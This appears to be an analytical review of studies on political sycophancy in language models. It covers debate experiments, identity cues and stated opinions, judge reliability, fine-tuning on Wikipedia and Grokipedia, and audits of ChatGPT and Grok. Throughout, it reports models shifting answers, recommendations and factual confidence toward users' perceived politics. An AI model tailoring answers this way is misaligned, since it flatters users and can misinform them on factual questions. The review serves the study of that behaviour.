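Assigning both positions to users of every orientation reduced the Left–Right gap from 36.5 to 13.6 points. The gap shrank mainly because the models strongly preferred progressive positions, and left-leaning users get most of the benefit of that preference when users choose their own side. In Argument mode, the models ended up adopting 68.4 percent of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7 percent of arguments for conservative ones.

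In Argument mode, Left users who defended progressive positions reached 80.1 percent adoption, close to the 81.9 percent they reached in Persona mode, where users chose their own positions. Radical Right users who defended conservative positions reached 10.8 percent in Argument mode, compared with 18.6 percent in Persona mode. Taking the progressive side of about one in five propositions in Persona mode would explain the difference, since Radical Right users reached 45.9 percent when they defended progressive positions in Argument mode. Their profile allows for this because it includes hostility to global corporations.

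The gap between a Left user arguing the progressive side and a Radical Right user arguing the conservative side is 69 points, but the user's orientation accounts for only about 30 of them. If users had picked their own side, researchers would attribute all 69 points to the user.

The Persona mode regression adjusted for the distance between the model's first answer and the user's view, and the gap was still 36.5 points. This adjustment does not account for how readily the model moves toward a progressive or a conservative position once someone argues for it.

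### Two separate advantages

The advantage of Left over Radical Right users looks larger on progressive positions, at 34 points, than on conservative ones, at 26. One might conclude that the models gave users extra credit for defending the position that suits their politics. On the log-odds scale, this difference disappears:

| Position defended | Log-odds, Left users | Log-odds, Radical Right users | Gap |
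|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 1.39 (80.1%) | −0.16 (45.9%) | 1.56 |
| Conservative | −0.53 (37.0%) | −2.11 (10.8%) | 1.58 |

A gap of 1.56 or 1.58 means that the odds of adoption were almost five times as high for the Left user, whichever position that user defended. Down the columns, defending a progressive position multiplied the odds by about seven for both kinds of user. The simplest description is that the models favored progressive positions and, separately, left-framed arguments. A match between the user and the position did not raise the odds further.

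The close agreement between 1.56 and 1.58 is partly luck. Each percentage rests on about 8,900 conversations. If these were all independent, the difference between the two gaps would be uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, but the conversations repeat the same 62 propositions, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The percentages also pool four models and many topics, so opposite effects of matching on different propositions could cancel out. Still, the average effect of matching is likely to be small compared with a gap of about 1.6.

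The advantage for left-framed arguments appeared in all four models and on most topics, and was largest on propositions about authority and international affairs. The researchers also repeated Argument mode with Qwen3-32B on 50 current policy proposals, in case the Political Compass propositions were unusual. Adoption was 40.8 percent for Radical Left users, 35.0 percent for Left users, about 19 percent for both Center and Right users, and 8.8 percent for Radical Right users. The advantage of the left was therefore more consistent across the two tests than the ordering of the other groups.

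### Who is speaking and what is said

In Argument mode, Left and Right users give different reasons for the same position, and nothing else in the conversation reveals their politics. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the models as more receptive to left-leaning users, but the experiment can't show whether the models reacted to the user or to the argument.

The profiles make a model quite likely to react to the user's argument. The Radical Right profile calls for nationalist, authoritarian, ethnonationalist or anti-egalitarian reasoning, and a model trained to avoid endorsing such ideas may object to them whatever conclusion they support. The labeling rules treat that objection as a challenge, because they apply that label to any reply that disputes an important premise or the user's framing, even if the model agrees with the user about the proposition itself.

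Conversion depends only on which side the model ends up on, whatever the reasons. In Argument mode, the Left–Right gap was 9.4 points for conversion, compared with 13.6 for adoption. Compared with Center users, Radical Left users were 7.2 points more likely to bring an opposed model over to their side but only 2.6 points more likely to have their argument adopted. The models may have accepted the conclusion without fully adopting the anti-capitalist reasons for it. However, the two outcomes cover different sets of conversations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

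Research on moral judgment also suggests that the content of the arguments matters. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. The Left profile in the debate experiment appeals to equality and protection from domination, and the Right profile to order, tradition and national continuity. Models with those moral weights would favor the Left user's reasons no matter who offered them.

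*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that isolated the effect of the speaker by having AI systems rate the strength of identical texts attributed to different organizations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names, at 0.742 and 0.721. The name alone therefore affected the ratings, but it didn't consistently help or hurt the left-wing source. The low score occurred when the source was unlikely to make the argument. Not every system behaved this way, and GPT-4o's ratings differed little between sources on every text tested.

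If the models in the debate experiment had mainly been judging the speaker in this way, Left users should have lost some of their advantage when they defended conservative positions. They lost none of it in log-odds, which favors the explanation that the models were responding to the arguments themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models and tasks differ, and a conservative position defended with left-wing reasons may not seem out of character.

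The result might also reflect argument quality, if GPT-5.6 Sol writes better arguments from left-wing premises. Human annotators identified the intended orientation of 92 percent of a sample of arguments and the intended side of 96 percent. The researchers also asked them to check that the arguments were of comparable quality, but give no figure for that check. Message length doesn't explain the result, since adjusting for it changed the Argument mode gap by only 0.1 points.

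The labels could also be politically biased, because language models assigned them. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three model judges scored a deliberately balanced answer as moderately left-leaning. The judges in the debate experiment had the easier task of deciding whether a reply accepted the user's argument. On 100 replies, their labels agreed well with human labels, scoring 93.5 out of 100 for adoption. Errors at that rate could create most of a 13.6-point gap only if nearly all of them favored Left users. That is unlikely, but 100 replies are too few to check whether the errors were balanced.

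### Which conversations count

Conversion and transition to adoption each leave out part of the data, and this affects what the gaps mean.

A model can convert to the user's position only if it disagreed at the start. In Persona mode, it did so in about 35 percent of conversations. Its disagreements with Left users were mostly on propositions where its first answer was conservative, and those with Right users were mostly on propositions where its first answer was progressive. If a left-leaning model's occasional conservative answers are easier to change than its progressive ones, Left users will convert it more often even if it treats both kinds of user alike. The Left–Right gap in conversion was about 27 points in this mode.

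Argument mode largely solves this problem. The model gives its first answer before it has any information about the user, and users of every orientation then argue both sides, so Left and Right users face the same kinds of initial disagreement. This makes the 9.4-point gap a much fairer comparison. The problem remains when comparing positions instead of users. Progressive arguments can convert a model only on propositions where its first answer was conservative, so the conversion rate for progressive positions, which is 23.7 points higher after adjustment, may partly reflect which propositions those were.

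The bias in Transition to adoption probably runs in the other direction. The measure covers only conversations in which the model's first reply did not adopt the user's argument. The model adopted Left users' arguments in its first reply more often, so their remaining conversations were probably harder than those of Right users. The Left–Right gap of 14.3 points in Argument mode may therefore understate how much more persuasive the Left users' arguments were.

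### Two users in the same conversation

A model might agree with each user separately and still refuse to take sides between them, so Elbouanani and colleagues also showed models both sides of a debate. In the Debate.org version, the models saw both people's messages word for word in their original order. The models preferred the Left participant in 61 percent of the comparisons that included one, and the Right participant in 33 percent of those that included one. The figures were 52 percent for the Radical Left and 25 percent for the Radical Right.

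These preferences had little to do with who had won the original debate. The model favored the human voters' winner 56.9 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and the voters' verdicts varied far less with the debaters' politics than the model's preferences did. The voters had political views too, so their verdicts aren't a neutral measure of debating skill, but they don't suggest that Left participants were much better debaters.

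The result is evidence against the idea that the models merely went along with whoever was speaking, since every conversation had two opponents. But it doesn't separate the effect of the user from that of the position, because the original debaters had chosen their own sides. To separate them, the researchers ran 14,880 controlled conversations in which two simulated users of different orientations argued against each other, swapping which user defended which side and balancing the order of speaking. Left-leaning users still did better than right-leaning ones.

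The researchers tested no proprietary models because of the cost, so it is less clear how far their findings extend to commercial assistants. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants, including proprietary ones. On each of 38 topics, a simulated user argued in Brazilian Portuguese for a claim in one conversation and against it in another. The typical assistant sided with the user both times on 79 percent of topics, compared with 50 percent when the user asked for its opinion directly. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) had similarly found that models agreed more after supporting arguments and disagreed more after opposing ones.

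Gemini 3.1 Pro sided with both users on 87 percent of topics in debate, GPT-5.4 on 76 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8 percent. A model that sides with both users on almost every topic can't have much preference left for progressive positions by the end of a debate, so the strong preference in the four open models may not hold for some commercial ones. This study can't show whether the commercial assistants favor left-framed arguments, because it didn't vary the users' political orientation independently of the position they defended.

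### How both findings can be true

Törnberg and Schimmel found larger shifts toward conservatives, which is compatible with these results because a shift is measured from the model's default answer, while adoption is not.

The users also supply different information. Someone who says "As a conservative Republican" states a political identity but gives no argument for the model to criticize, while the simulated user in a debate argues for a position without stating an identity. A model could pick the conservative option when a conservative only asks a question, then object when the same person argues for that option.

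A made-up model shows how the two patterns can arise together. Suppose it gives the progressive answer 75 percent of the time by default, and either party label moves its log-odds by 1.5 toward the user's side. It then shifts 18 points to the left for the progressive and 35 to the right for the conservative. Now suppose that a left-framed argument also moves the log-odds by 1.5 toward whichever position it supports, but a right-framed one moves them by only 0.7:

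| Position defended | Accepted from left-leaning user | Accepted from right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 93% | 86% |
| Conservative | 60% | 40% |

This model shifts almost twice as far for the conservative label, yet it accepts either position more often from the left-leaning user. The rightward shift would still be larger if the conservative label were somewhat weaker than the progressive one. For example, if the conservative label moved the log-odds by only 1.2, the rightward shift would be 28 points. A much weaker label would reverse the result, so the two patterns are compatible only if the model doesn't discount conservative labels as heavily as it discounts right-framed arguments.

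The debate experiment shows some sign of both patterns. Between the first reply and the fifth in Argument mode, adoption of progressive positions rose from 40.3 to 68.4 percent, and adoption of conservative positions rose from 7.3 to 26.7 percent. The progressive gain is larger in percentage points (28 against 19), but the odds of adoption rose more for conservative positions (about 4.6-fold against 3.2-fold). At the fifth reply, the models still adopted progressive positions far more often than conservative ones.

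*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found a similar asymmetry to the one with party labels in AI agents that remember facts about their users. When an agent's memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources it cited moved 0.12 points to the right, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. When the memory identified the user as a Democrat, the sources moved 0.035 points to the left, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the citations already leaned left and had less room to move further. The rightward shift is an average across six models and was significant individually in only two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

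However, the two original experiments tested different models, six in Törnberg and Schimmel's and four in the debate experiment, so each pattern may be strong in some models and weak in others.

### Training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

If models favor left-framed arguments, the text they learned from is a plausible cause. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three openly documented model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and about 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is only a correlation across a few issues, and it concerns the models' own opinions rather than their responses to users.

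Elbouanani and colleagues changed the training text directly. They took 52,304 political articles that exist both in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI created as a rival. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each version, adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. All the copies then went through the same controlled debates. The table shows by how many percentage points adoption was higher for Left than for Right users:

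| Model | Before extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Neither gap after Grokipedia differs significantly from zero. The researchers describe the ordering in Qwen3-8B as reversed. Its raw adoption rates did favor right-leaning users, but the adjusted gap is compatible with no preference for either side. The difference between the two encyclopedias is much clearer, at 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

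The gap in Qwen3-32B fell from +14.3 to +0.1 after training on Grokipedia, but Grokipedia's politics probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Training on Wikipedia instead reduced the gap to +8.6, about 40 percent of the drop seen with Grokipedia. Further training on encyclopedia articles may have weakened some of the model's earlier habits as an assistant.

The experiment is good evidence that training text can widen or narrow the receptiveness gap. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the text matters, because the encyclopedias differ in more than politics. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles are longer on average than Wikipedia's, have many more citations and rely more often on questionable sources, although some are exact copies.

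*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared how Grokipedia and Wikipedia describe American politicians, scoring each sentence by whether the writer seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten biographies of Republicans read as more conservative in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but only about half of those of Democrats did. The more conservative a politician was, the more conservative their biography tended to be, and this relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Text like this could teach a model to present conservative views more sympathetically without making it hostile to liberal ones. That would fit a gap that closed instead of reversing, but it is speculation, since biographies of politicians are only part of the models' training data.

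The difference between Left and Right users could also shrink toward zero without any change in a model's preferences, if the model stopped adopting almost anyone's arguments. The researchers report relative adoption after the extra training but not the underlying percentages. For Qwen3-32B, the confidence interval after training on Grokipedia, from −0.9 to +1.2, is half as wide as the one after training on Wikipedia. Adoption rates close to 0 or 100 percent would produce such a narrow interval, but so would more uniform behavior across propositions. The interval for Qwen3-8B does not narrow in this way, so its result is more convincing.

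The experiment doesn't establish where the original receptiveness gap came from. The extra training on Grokipedia could have corrected an imbalance in the text the models first learned from, or it could have offset a preference they acquired when developers trained them as assistants. Evidence on models' own opinions is divided. Ceron and colleagues found the link between data and opinions in most base models, before any assistant training, while Aldahoul and colleagues found base models near the center and assistant versions well to the left. The experiment also doesn't show how the extra training affected the models' default positions or their response to a party label, so a smaller receptiveness gap need not mean a smaller shift asymmetry.

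## Identity labels and stated opinions as separate signals

A user can reveal their politics by naming a group they belong to (an identity cue) or by giving their own view on the question (a stated opinion). The difference can be small, as in the prompts from *Two new datasets for evaluating political sycophancy in LLMs*, where a user called Josh asks whether the model agrees with a political claim. In one version he first says that he agrees with it, and in others he says only that he is a Democrat or a Republican.

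A model can match a stated opinion directly, but when a user gives only their party, it must first guess what they think of the claim. If its answers then shift more for conservatives than for liberals, this could be because it guesses more extreme views for conservatives or because it is more likely to follow its guesses about them.

### Guessing a view and following it

Suppose a model with default position N guesses that the user's view is v and closes a fraction w of the gap:

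shift = w(v − N)

Take two models with defaults at 0. The first closes 40 percent of the gap for everyone, but guesses that conservatives stand at +1 and progressives at only −0.5. The second guesses +1 and −1, but closes 40 percent of the gap for conservatives and 20 percent for progressives. Both move 0.4 for the conservative label and 0.2 for the progressive one. They differ once the users state opinions, here at +0.5 and −0.5:

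| Source of the asymmetry | Conservative label | Progressive label | Conservative opinion | Progressive opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guess | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The willingness to follow | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If an asymmetry between left-leaning and right-leaning users disappears when they state their views, it probably came from how the model inferred those views from identity labels. This conclusion does not hold if the model treats labels and stated opinions differently in a way that depends on the user's side.

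Törnberg and Schimmel collected models' guesses about what each user wanted, and these were slightly more one-sided for the progressive than for the conservative. The guesses show little sign that the models took the label "conservative" too literally and overestimated how conservative the user's views were. That error would be plausible, because many Americans who call themselves conservative hold more moderate views on specific policies than the label suggests.

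Outside politics, *When Truth Is Overridden* found that simple statements of opinion reliably produced sycophancy, but claims of expertise had a negligible effect. This may be because "I am an expert" doesn't reveal which answer the user prefers, as "I am a Republican" often does.

### Thirteen models and nine kinds of user

Fu and colleagues varied identity labels and stated opinions independently in their experiment with 13 models. For each of 450 political dilemmas in 30 policy areas, they had GPT-4.1 write a short invented news item with one fact for each side. In one item, a city's higher minimum wage raises low earners' pay by 20 percent, but 12 percent of small businesses report moving operations elsewhere.

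Each model commented on the news item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political group, with the user's opinion, and with both. The descriptions covered the nine groups in Pew's 2021 political typology. The opinions were short first-person texts that stressed one of the two facts and often ended by inviting agreement. Three language models then scored every comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers measured how far the scores shifted from the average for the news item alone.

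All 13 models responded to the group descriptions, as noted earlier, and opinions moved most of them toward the user's view. But the models that moved most for one signal tended to move least for the other. The researchers measured the gap between each model's rightward and leftward movement, which they call directional susceptibility:

| Model | Gap from group descriptions | Gap from opinions |
|---|---|---|
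| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative value means that Kimi's comments were further left after a conservative opinion than after a liberal one. A test that used only stated opinions would not show how strongly this model responds to group membership.

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76, with an approximate 95 percent interval of −0.92 to −0.36. The correlation is probably negative, but its exact size is uncertain because there are so few models.

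The judges also flagged comments that treated one side as the only defensible one. Averaging the paper's figures over its five policy domains gives these shares for four of the models:

| Model | News item alone | With group description | With opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 37% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 51% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28% | 64% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 17% | 63% |

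Across the whole sample, the share of one-sided comments rose from 18 percent to 30 percent with a group description and 38 percent with an opinion. Fu and colleagues conclude that matching a user's identity is harder to notice than matching a stated opinion, since the comments look more balanced. That doesn't hold for Kimi, GLM or Gemma, which became more one-sided in response to the description than to the opinion. Kimi became somewhat less one-sided when the user gave an opinion. It may have been arguing the side the user had left out, which would also explain why its comments moved away from the user's opinion.

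The group description came in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, while the opinion came in the user's message, which complicates the contrast between them. The researchers swapped the two locations for 30 news items and still found a significant effect of identity in Qwen3-32B and of opinion in Llama. However, they tested only one signal in each model, so this check doesn't show that the models would keep their opposite rankings of the two signals if both came from the same place.

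The descriptions include opinions as well as a label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy, which largely reveals the user's position on a dilemma about military spending.

### Which side moved the models further

Directional susceptibility is the total distance between a model's answers to the two kinds of user, so it can't show whether the model moves more for one side. A model that moved 8 points for conservatives and none for progressives would score 8, and so would a model that moved 4 points for each.

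The largest shifts that Fu and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much further two models moved right than left. With group descriptions alone, Kimi and GLM moved as far as 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. These two extremes apparently come from different models, because they add up to 16.0, while Kimi's gap was 15.8 and GLM's was 14.4. Kimi therefore moved either 9.0 points right and 6.8 left or 8.8 right and 7.0 left, which is about 2 points further right in both cases. By the same reasoning, GLM moved between 0.4 and 3.6 points further right.

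This calculation assumes that the gap runs between a model's two most extreme shifts, which fits the paper's description of Llama and Mistral. If so, Kimi moved about 1.3 times as far for conservatives, far less than the eight-to-one ratio Törnberg and Schimmel reported for party labels. Kimi and GLM responded more strongly to identity than the other models, so they may not be typical.

A slightly left-leaning default would be enough to produce Kimi's ratio. If the model places its most extreme users at −10 and +10 and moves the same fraction of the way from its default toward each, a default of about −1.3 gives a ratio of 1.3. The paper's tables cover one-sidedness, refusals and significance tests but not default scores on the left-right scale, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

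### When the user gives both

Adding an opinion to a group description moved the models less than the sum of the shifts each produced separately. The average size of the combined shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the two separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. Fu and colleagues call this pattern sub-additive.

Part of this result comes from the arithmetic, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the shifts and ignored their direction. Suppose a group description moves a model 5 points to the right and a liberal opinion moves it 4 points to the left. If the two effects simply add, the model ends up 1 point to the right, yet the separate sizes sum to 9. Signals that push in opposite directions therefore look sub-additive even when their effects add exactly.

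The better evidence comes from users whose stated opinion fits their group. With both signals, models shifted by an average of 5.4 to 6.4 points, which was still less than the sum of the shifts from each signal alone. This is most likely because the two signals overlap. If a model already predicts that a conservative user will dislike a regulation, the user adds little information by stating it. The ends of the scale may also limit shifts in models such as Kimi, which moved by as much as 9.3 points with both signals.

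Models sometimes followed the identity label when it conflicted with the stated opinion. When a Committed Conservative gave an opinion that the researchers had classified as left-leaning, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. The models may have given more weight to the label than to the user's own words, but some of the opinions may not have conflicted with the label at all.

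For this condition, GPT-4.1 wrote each opinion in the voice of the user's group. In one example from the paper, it wrote a supposedly right-leaning text about parental leave in the voice of the Outsider Left, a young and liberal group. The text mentions that some parents arranged leave with their employers, but then calls this a matter of luck and argues for paid leave as a right, which is the left-leaning position. If the left-leaning texts in conservative voices likewise argued for the right-leaning position, a rightward shift would be unsurprising.

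### A smaller shift for the most conservative user

Under proportional accommodation, a model would move further right the further right the user is. But six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. The same drop appeared when the user also stated an opinion.

A straight-line model would hide the reversal. Suppose a language model shifts by 2, 4, 6 and 3 points for four increasingly conservative users. The best-fitting line rises by half a point per user, so it predicts an increase from 4.0 to 4.5 between the third and fourth users, when the actual shift fell from 6 to 3. An analyst who saw only the slope would conclude that the language model accommodates conservatives weakly, when it accommodates most of them strongly and the last one much less.

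The choice of label can also reverse the measured asymmetry. If the same model shifted 5 points for a progressive, its shift asymmetry would be +1 if the third user represented conservatives and −2 if the fourth did. An experiment with only one label on each side can't detect this reversal.

Fu and colleagues noticed that the affected models switched to detached commentary, which suggests that the models read the prompt differently rather than reaching a limit on how far they could shift their answers. Alternatively, the description may have been less useful to the models because it focuses on religion, the military, Donald Trump and vaccines, which have little to do with many of the dilemmas about electric vehicles, trade or digital privacy.

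The researchers describe this drop only for the right, but Bućan and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the economic left when they told models to play a radical persona. The drop may therefore not be a response to conservatism itself.

### What the judges' scores can support

All of these shifts depend on scores from the three judge models. Fu and colleagues compared those scores with human ratings of 100 comments from the condition with both signals, where the judges agreed least with one another. The average judge score and average human rating had a correlation of 0.626, so one accounts for about 39 percent of the variation in the other. That is enough to support the general direction of large shifts, but not to rank models with similar results.

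The judge's scores could also correlate well with human ratings and still distort the comparison between left and right. Subtracting the baseline would remove a constant error, such as rating every comment 2 points too far right. But a judge that exaggerated conservative positions by half would measure a shift from 0 to +4 as 6 points, and a shift from 0 to −4 as 4 points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an uneven scale.

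One example in the paper raises some concern about the judges' scores. Llama commented that stricter air quality rules were well-intentioned but could burden small businesses, and suggested a balanced approach that included support for them. The judges gave this comment an average of +8.5, although they were told to reserve scores of 8 and above for comments that explicitly put right-leaning values first. Many readers would probably call the comment mildly conservative.

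Other evidence suggests that language models don't recognize all political slants equally well. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, reports uneven performance in detecting extreme political bias. A model's own measured ideology didn't significantly predict its errors, so using models with centrist test scores as judges might not solve the problem.

### Slanted questions as a third signal

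Users often reveal their politics without naming a group or stating an opinion, because the wording of a question can assume one side's view. For example, someone who asks why the government doesn't stop an "invasion" at the border has made their view fairly clear. Slanted wording is a separate signal because the model could respond to the user's likely politics or accept the question's premise.

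OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5 on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question was neutral, two had a mild slant (one liberal and one conservative), and two used emotionally charged language (one from each side). GPT-5 thinking, one of the tested models, also graded all the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

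The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones across the model families. This is the opposite of what Törnberg and Schimmel found with party labels, even though both tests included GPT-4o and GPT-5. It agrees with the survey experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, in which wording that favored the liberal side moved answers further.

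The bias score doesn't show whether bias leans left or right. It rises when a model amplifies the user's slant, but also when the model dismisses the user's view, refuses without good reason, offers its own political opinion or leaves out one side. OpenAI found that dismissals and refusals were rare, so most of the bias came from the other three. Of these, opinions and omissions can go against the user's view. For example, a one-sided liberal answer to a conservative question would count as bias, even though the model hadn't accommodated the user.

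The score also measures how far an answer is from neutrality, not how far it moved from the model's default. Suppose the default is −0.1, slightly left of neutral. If a charged liberal question moves the model 0.3 to the left and a charged conservative one moves it 0.4 to the right, its answers are −0.4 and +0.3. The answer to the liberal question is more biased, although the conservative question moved the model further. This can happen only when the two shifts differ by less than twice the default's distance from neutral. Since OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions, a left-leaning default could hide a larger rightward shift in this test only if the difference were small.

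The questions themselves may explain more of the result. The charged liberal question about the border alleges racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military. These claims call for different answers. If the liberal questions were more emotional on average, or their premises easier to support with evidence, they could have a larger effect than the conservative ones even on a model that treats both sides alike.

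OpenAI was also testing its own products. It wrote the questions and used one of the tested models to grade the answers against its own standard of objectivity. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company's researchers thought the public probably perceives more bias than they had found. The American readers surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did rate OpenAI's models as the most slanted, but they judged the answers by their own sense of neutrality rather than OpenAI's.

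## Conversations in which the user's politics is inferred

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot never name a party. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues examined several hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations and found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. A model can match other users' opinions only by inferring them from whatever else those users say.

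In one example from *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, researchers told ChatGPT that a user put gun rights before gun control, thought abortion should be illegal, opposed diversity programs and had concerns about vaccination. When they asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended more border barriers and stricter immigration enforcement, although none of the four statements mentioned immigration.

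This extra step can create an asymmetry by itself. Suppose a model moves its answer by s toward the user's side when it recognizes that side, by s in the wrong direction when it mistakes the user for an opponent, and not at all when it makes no guess. If it recognizes a share c of users and mistakes a share m, then:

average shift = s(c − m)

Suppose a model shifts its answers by 0.4 toward whichever side it infers the user is on, and doesn't shift if it infers neither. If it recognizes 90 percent of left-leaning users and mistakes none for right-leaning, its average shift toward them is 0.36. If it recognizes 60 percent of right-leaning users and mistakes 20 percent for left-leaning, its average shift toward them is only 0.16. The model would seem to accommodate left-leaning users more than twice as much, even though it shifts equally far for every user whose politics it correctly recognizes.

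Models rarely refuse to guess a writer's politics when a researcher asks them to. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o gave a usable answer for 96 percent of texts from Debate.org and 97 percent of those from Reddit. For comparing left and right, however, it matters more whether wrong guesses are equally common for both groups.

### The AI Pandering audit

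In early 2026, Bisbee and colleagues audited ChatGPT-4o, by then an older model, and xAI's Grok. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five users: a populist right-wing activist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and a progressive activist. Each user argued in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, and the researchers ran every combination 100 times. The users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over many turns and tried to persuade the chatbot, but never stated their ideology.

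The audit measured three things:

- **Agreement:** The simulated user ended each conversation with one codeword if it had convinced the chatbot and another if it had given up. The researchers also calculated how similar the two sides' messages were.
- **Validation:** Ratings recorded how far the chatbot agreed, avoided disagreement, appealed to what other people think, and encouraged the user to discuss the view or act on it.
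- **Confidence:** After the conversations, the researchers asked how confident one can be, from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism.

The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Agreement ranged from 50 to 98 percent depending on persona and tone. The simulated users rarely changed their positions, so shifts in their views don't explain the agreement.

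The study's supplement reports no formal test of whether either chatbot accommodated one side more than the other. Agreement rates alone couldn't show this, because the personas defended different claims, and a chatbot could accept both without shifting its position toward either user's. The mainstream liberal argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, while the populist argued that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act.

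The researchers did check how recognizable the personas were, by asking GPT-4o which one had written each opening message. It attributed 36 percent of the populist conservative's messages to the progressive activist but never made the reverse mistake, and it identified the progressive correctly 88 percent of the time. By the formula above, a chatbot that made these errors would shift at least three times as far for the progressive as for the populist, even if it was equally willing to accommodate both. (For the populist, c − m is at most 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, compared with at least 0.88 for the progressive.)

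With the mainstream personas, GPT-4o instead made more errors on the liberal, mistaking 42 percent of the liberal's messages for a centrist's, compared with 19 percent of the conservative's. Unequal recognition could therefore favor either side, depending on which users a study compares.

The chatbots may not have made these errors in the conversations, where they saw many messages instead of one. ChatGPT expressed different levels of confidence in the 2020 elections to the two conservative personas, which GPT-4o often confused. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbot picks up subtle cues without explicitly labeling the user. ChatGPT could also have responded to what each user had claimed about elections, which requires no inference about their politics.

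### ChatGPT and Grok compared

The book recommendations give the clearest comparison of the two systems by side. The researchers classified 61 frequently recommended authors, who made up about half of all recommendations, as liberal, centrist or conservative. The table shows which personas received the liberal and conservative authors:

| | Two liberal personas | Centrist | Two conservative personas |
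|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, liberal authors | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| ChatGPT, conservative authors | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| Grok, liberal authors | 84% | 15% | 2% |
| Grok, conservative authors | 6% | 9% | 85% |

If the persona made no difference, every row would be 40, 20 and 40 percent. ChatGPT recommended liberal authors to everyone. It rarely recommended conservative authors, and did so mainly to conservatives. Grok matched both kinds of author to the user's politics almost equally. ChatGPT's pattern fits a left-leaning default, since a liberal user would receive mostly liberal authors even without any tailoring. However, the percentages show how recommendations of each kind of author were divided among users, not what share of each user's list they made up, so they don't show how far either system shifted its recommendations for anyone.

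Both chatbots also recommended news sources that matched the user's politics. When Bisbee and colleagues grouped outlets by media-bias ratings, Grok made 95 percent of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative personas and 81 percent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal personas. Grok therefore recommended right-wing outlets to a narrower range of users than left-wing outlets, although Bisbee and colleagues describe it as recommending conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did.

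Grok preferred conservative sources but was, if anything, less likely than ChatGPT to agree with the conservative side of an issue. It still agreed with that side more than half the time. Compared with ChatGPT, it gave users more encouragement to act on their views and favored liberals less in doing so.

### When the question has a factual answer

On factual questions, a chatbot can match both sides equally and still misinform one of them more. Suppose the evidence justifies a confidence of 100 that an election was secure, and a chatbot answers 90 by default. It then moves 10 points toward each user's view, answering 100 to a liberal who trusts the result and 80 to a conservative who doesn't. The liberal gets the correct answer, but the conservative's is off by 20 points. In general, equal shifts of s make one answer's error 2s larger than the other's, as long as neither answer goes past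 the correct one.

Users may be worse off when a chatbot accommodates their views. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyzes a formal model of an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the tilt but still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information about the facts.

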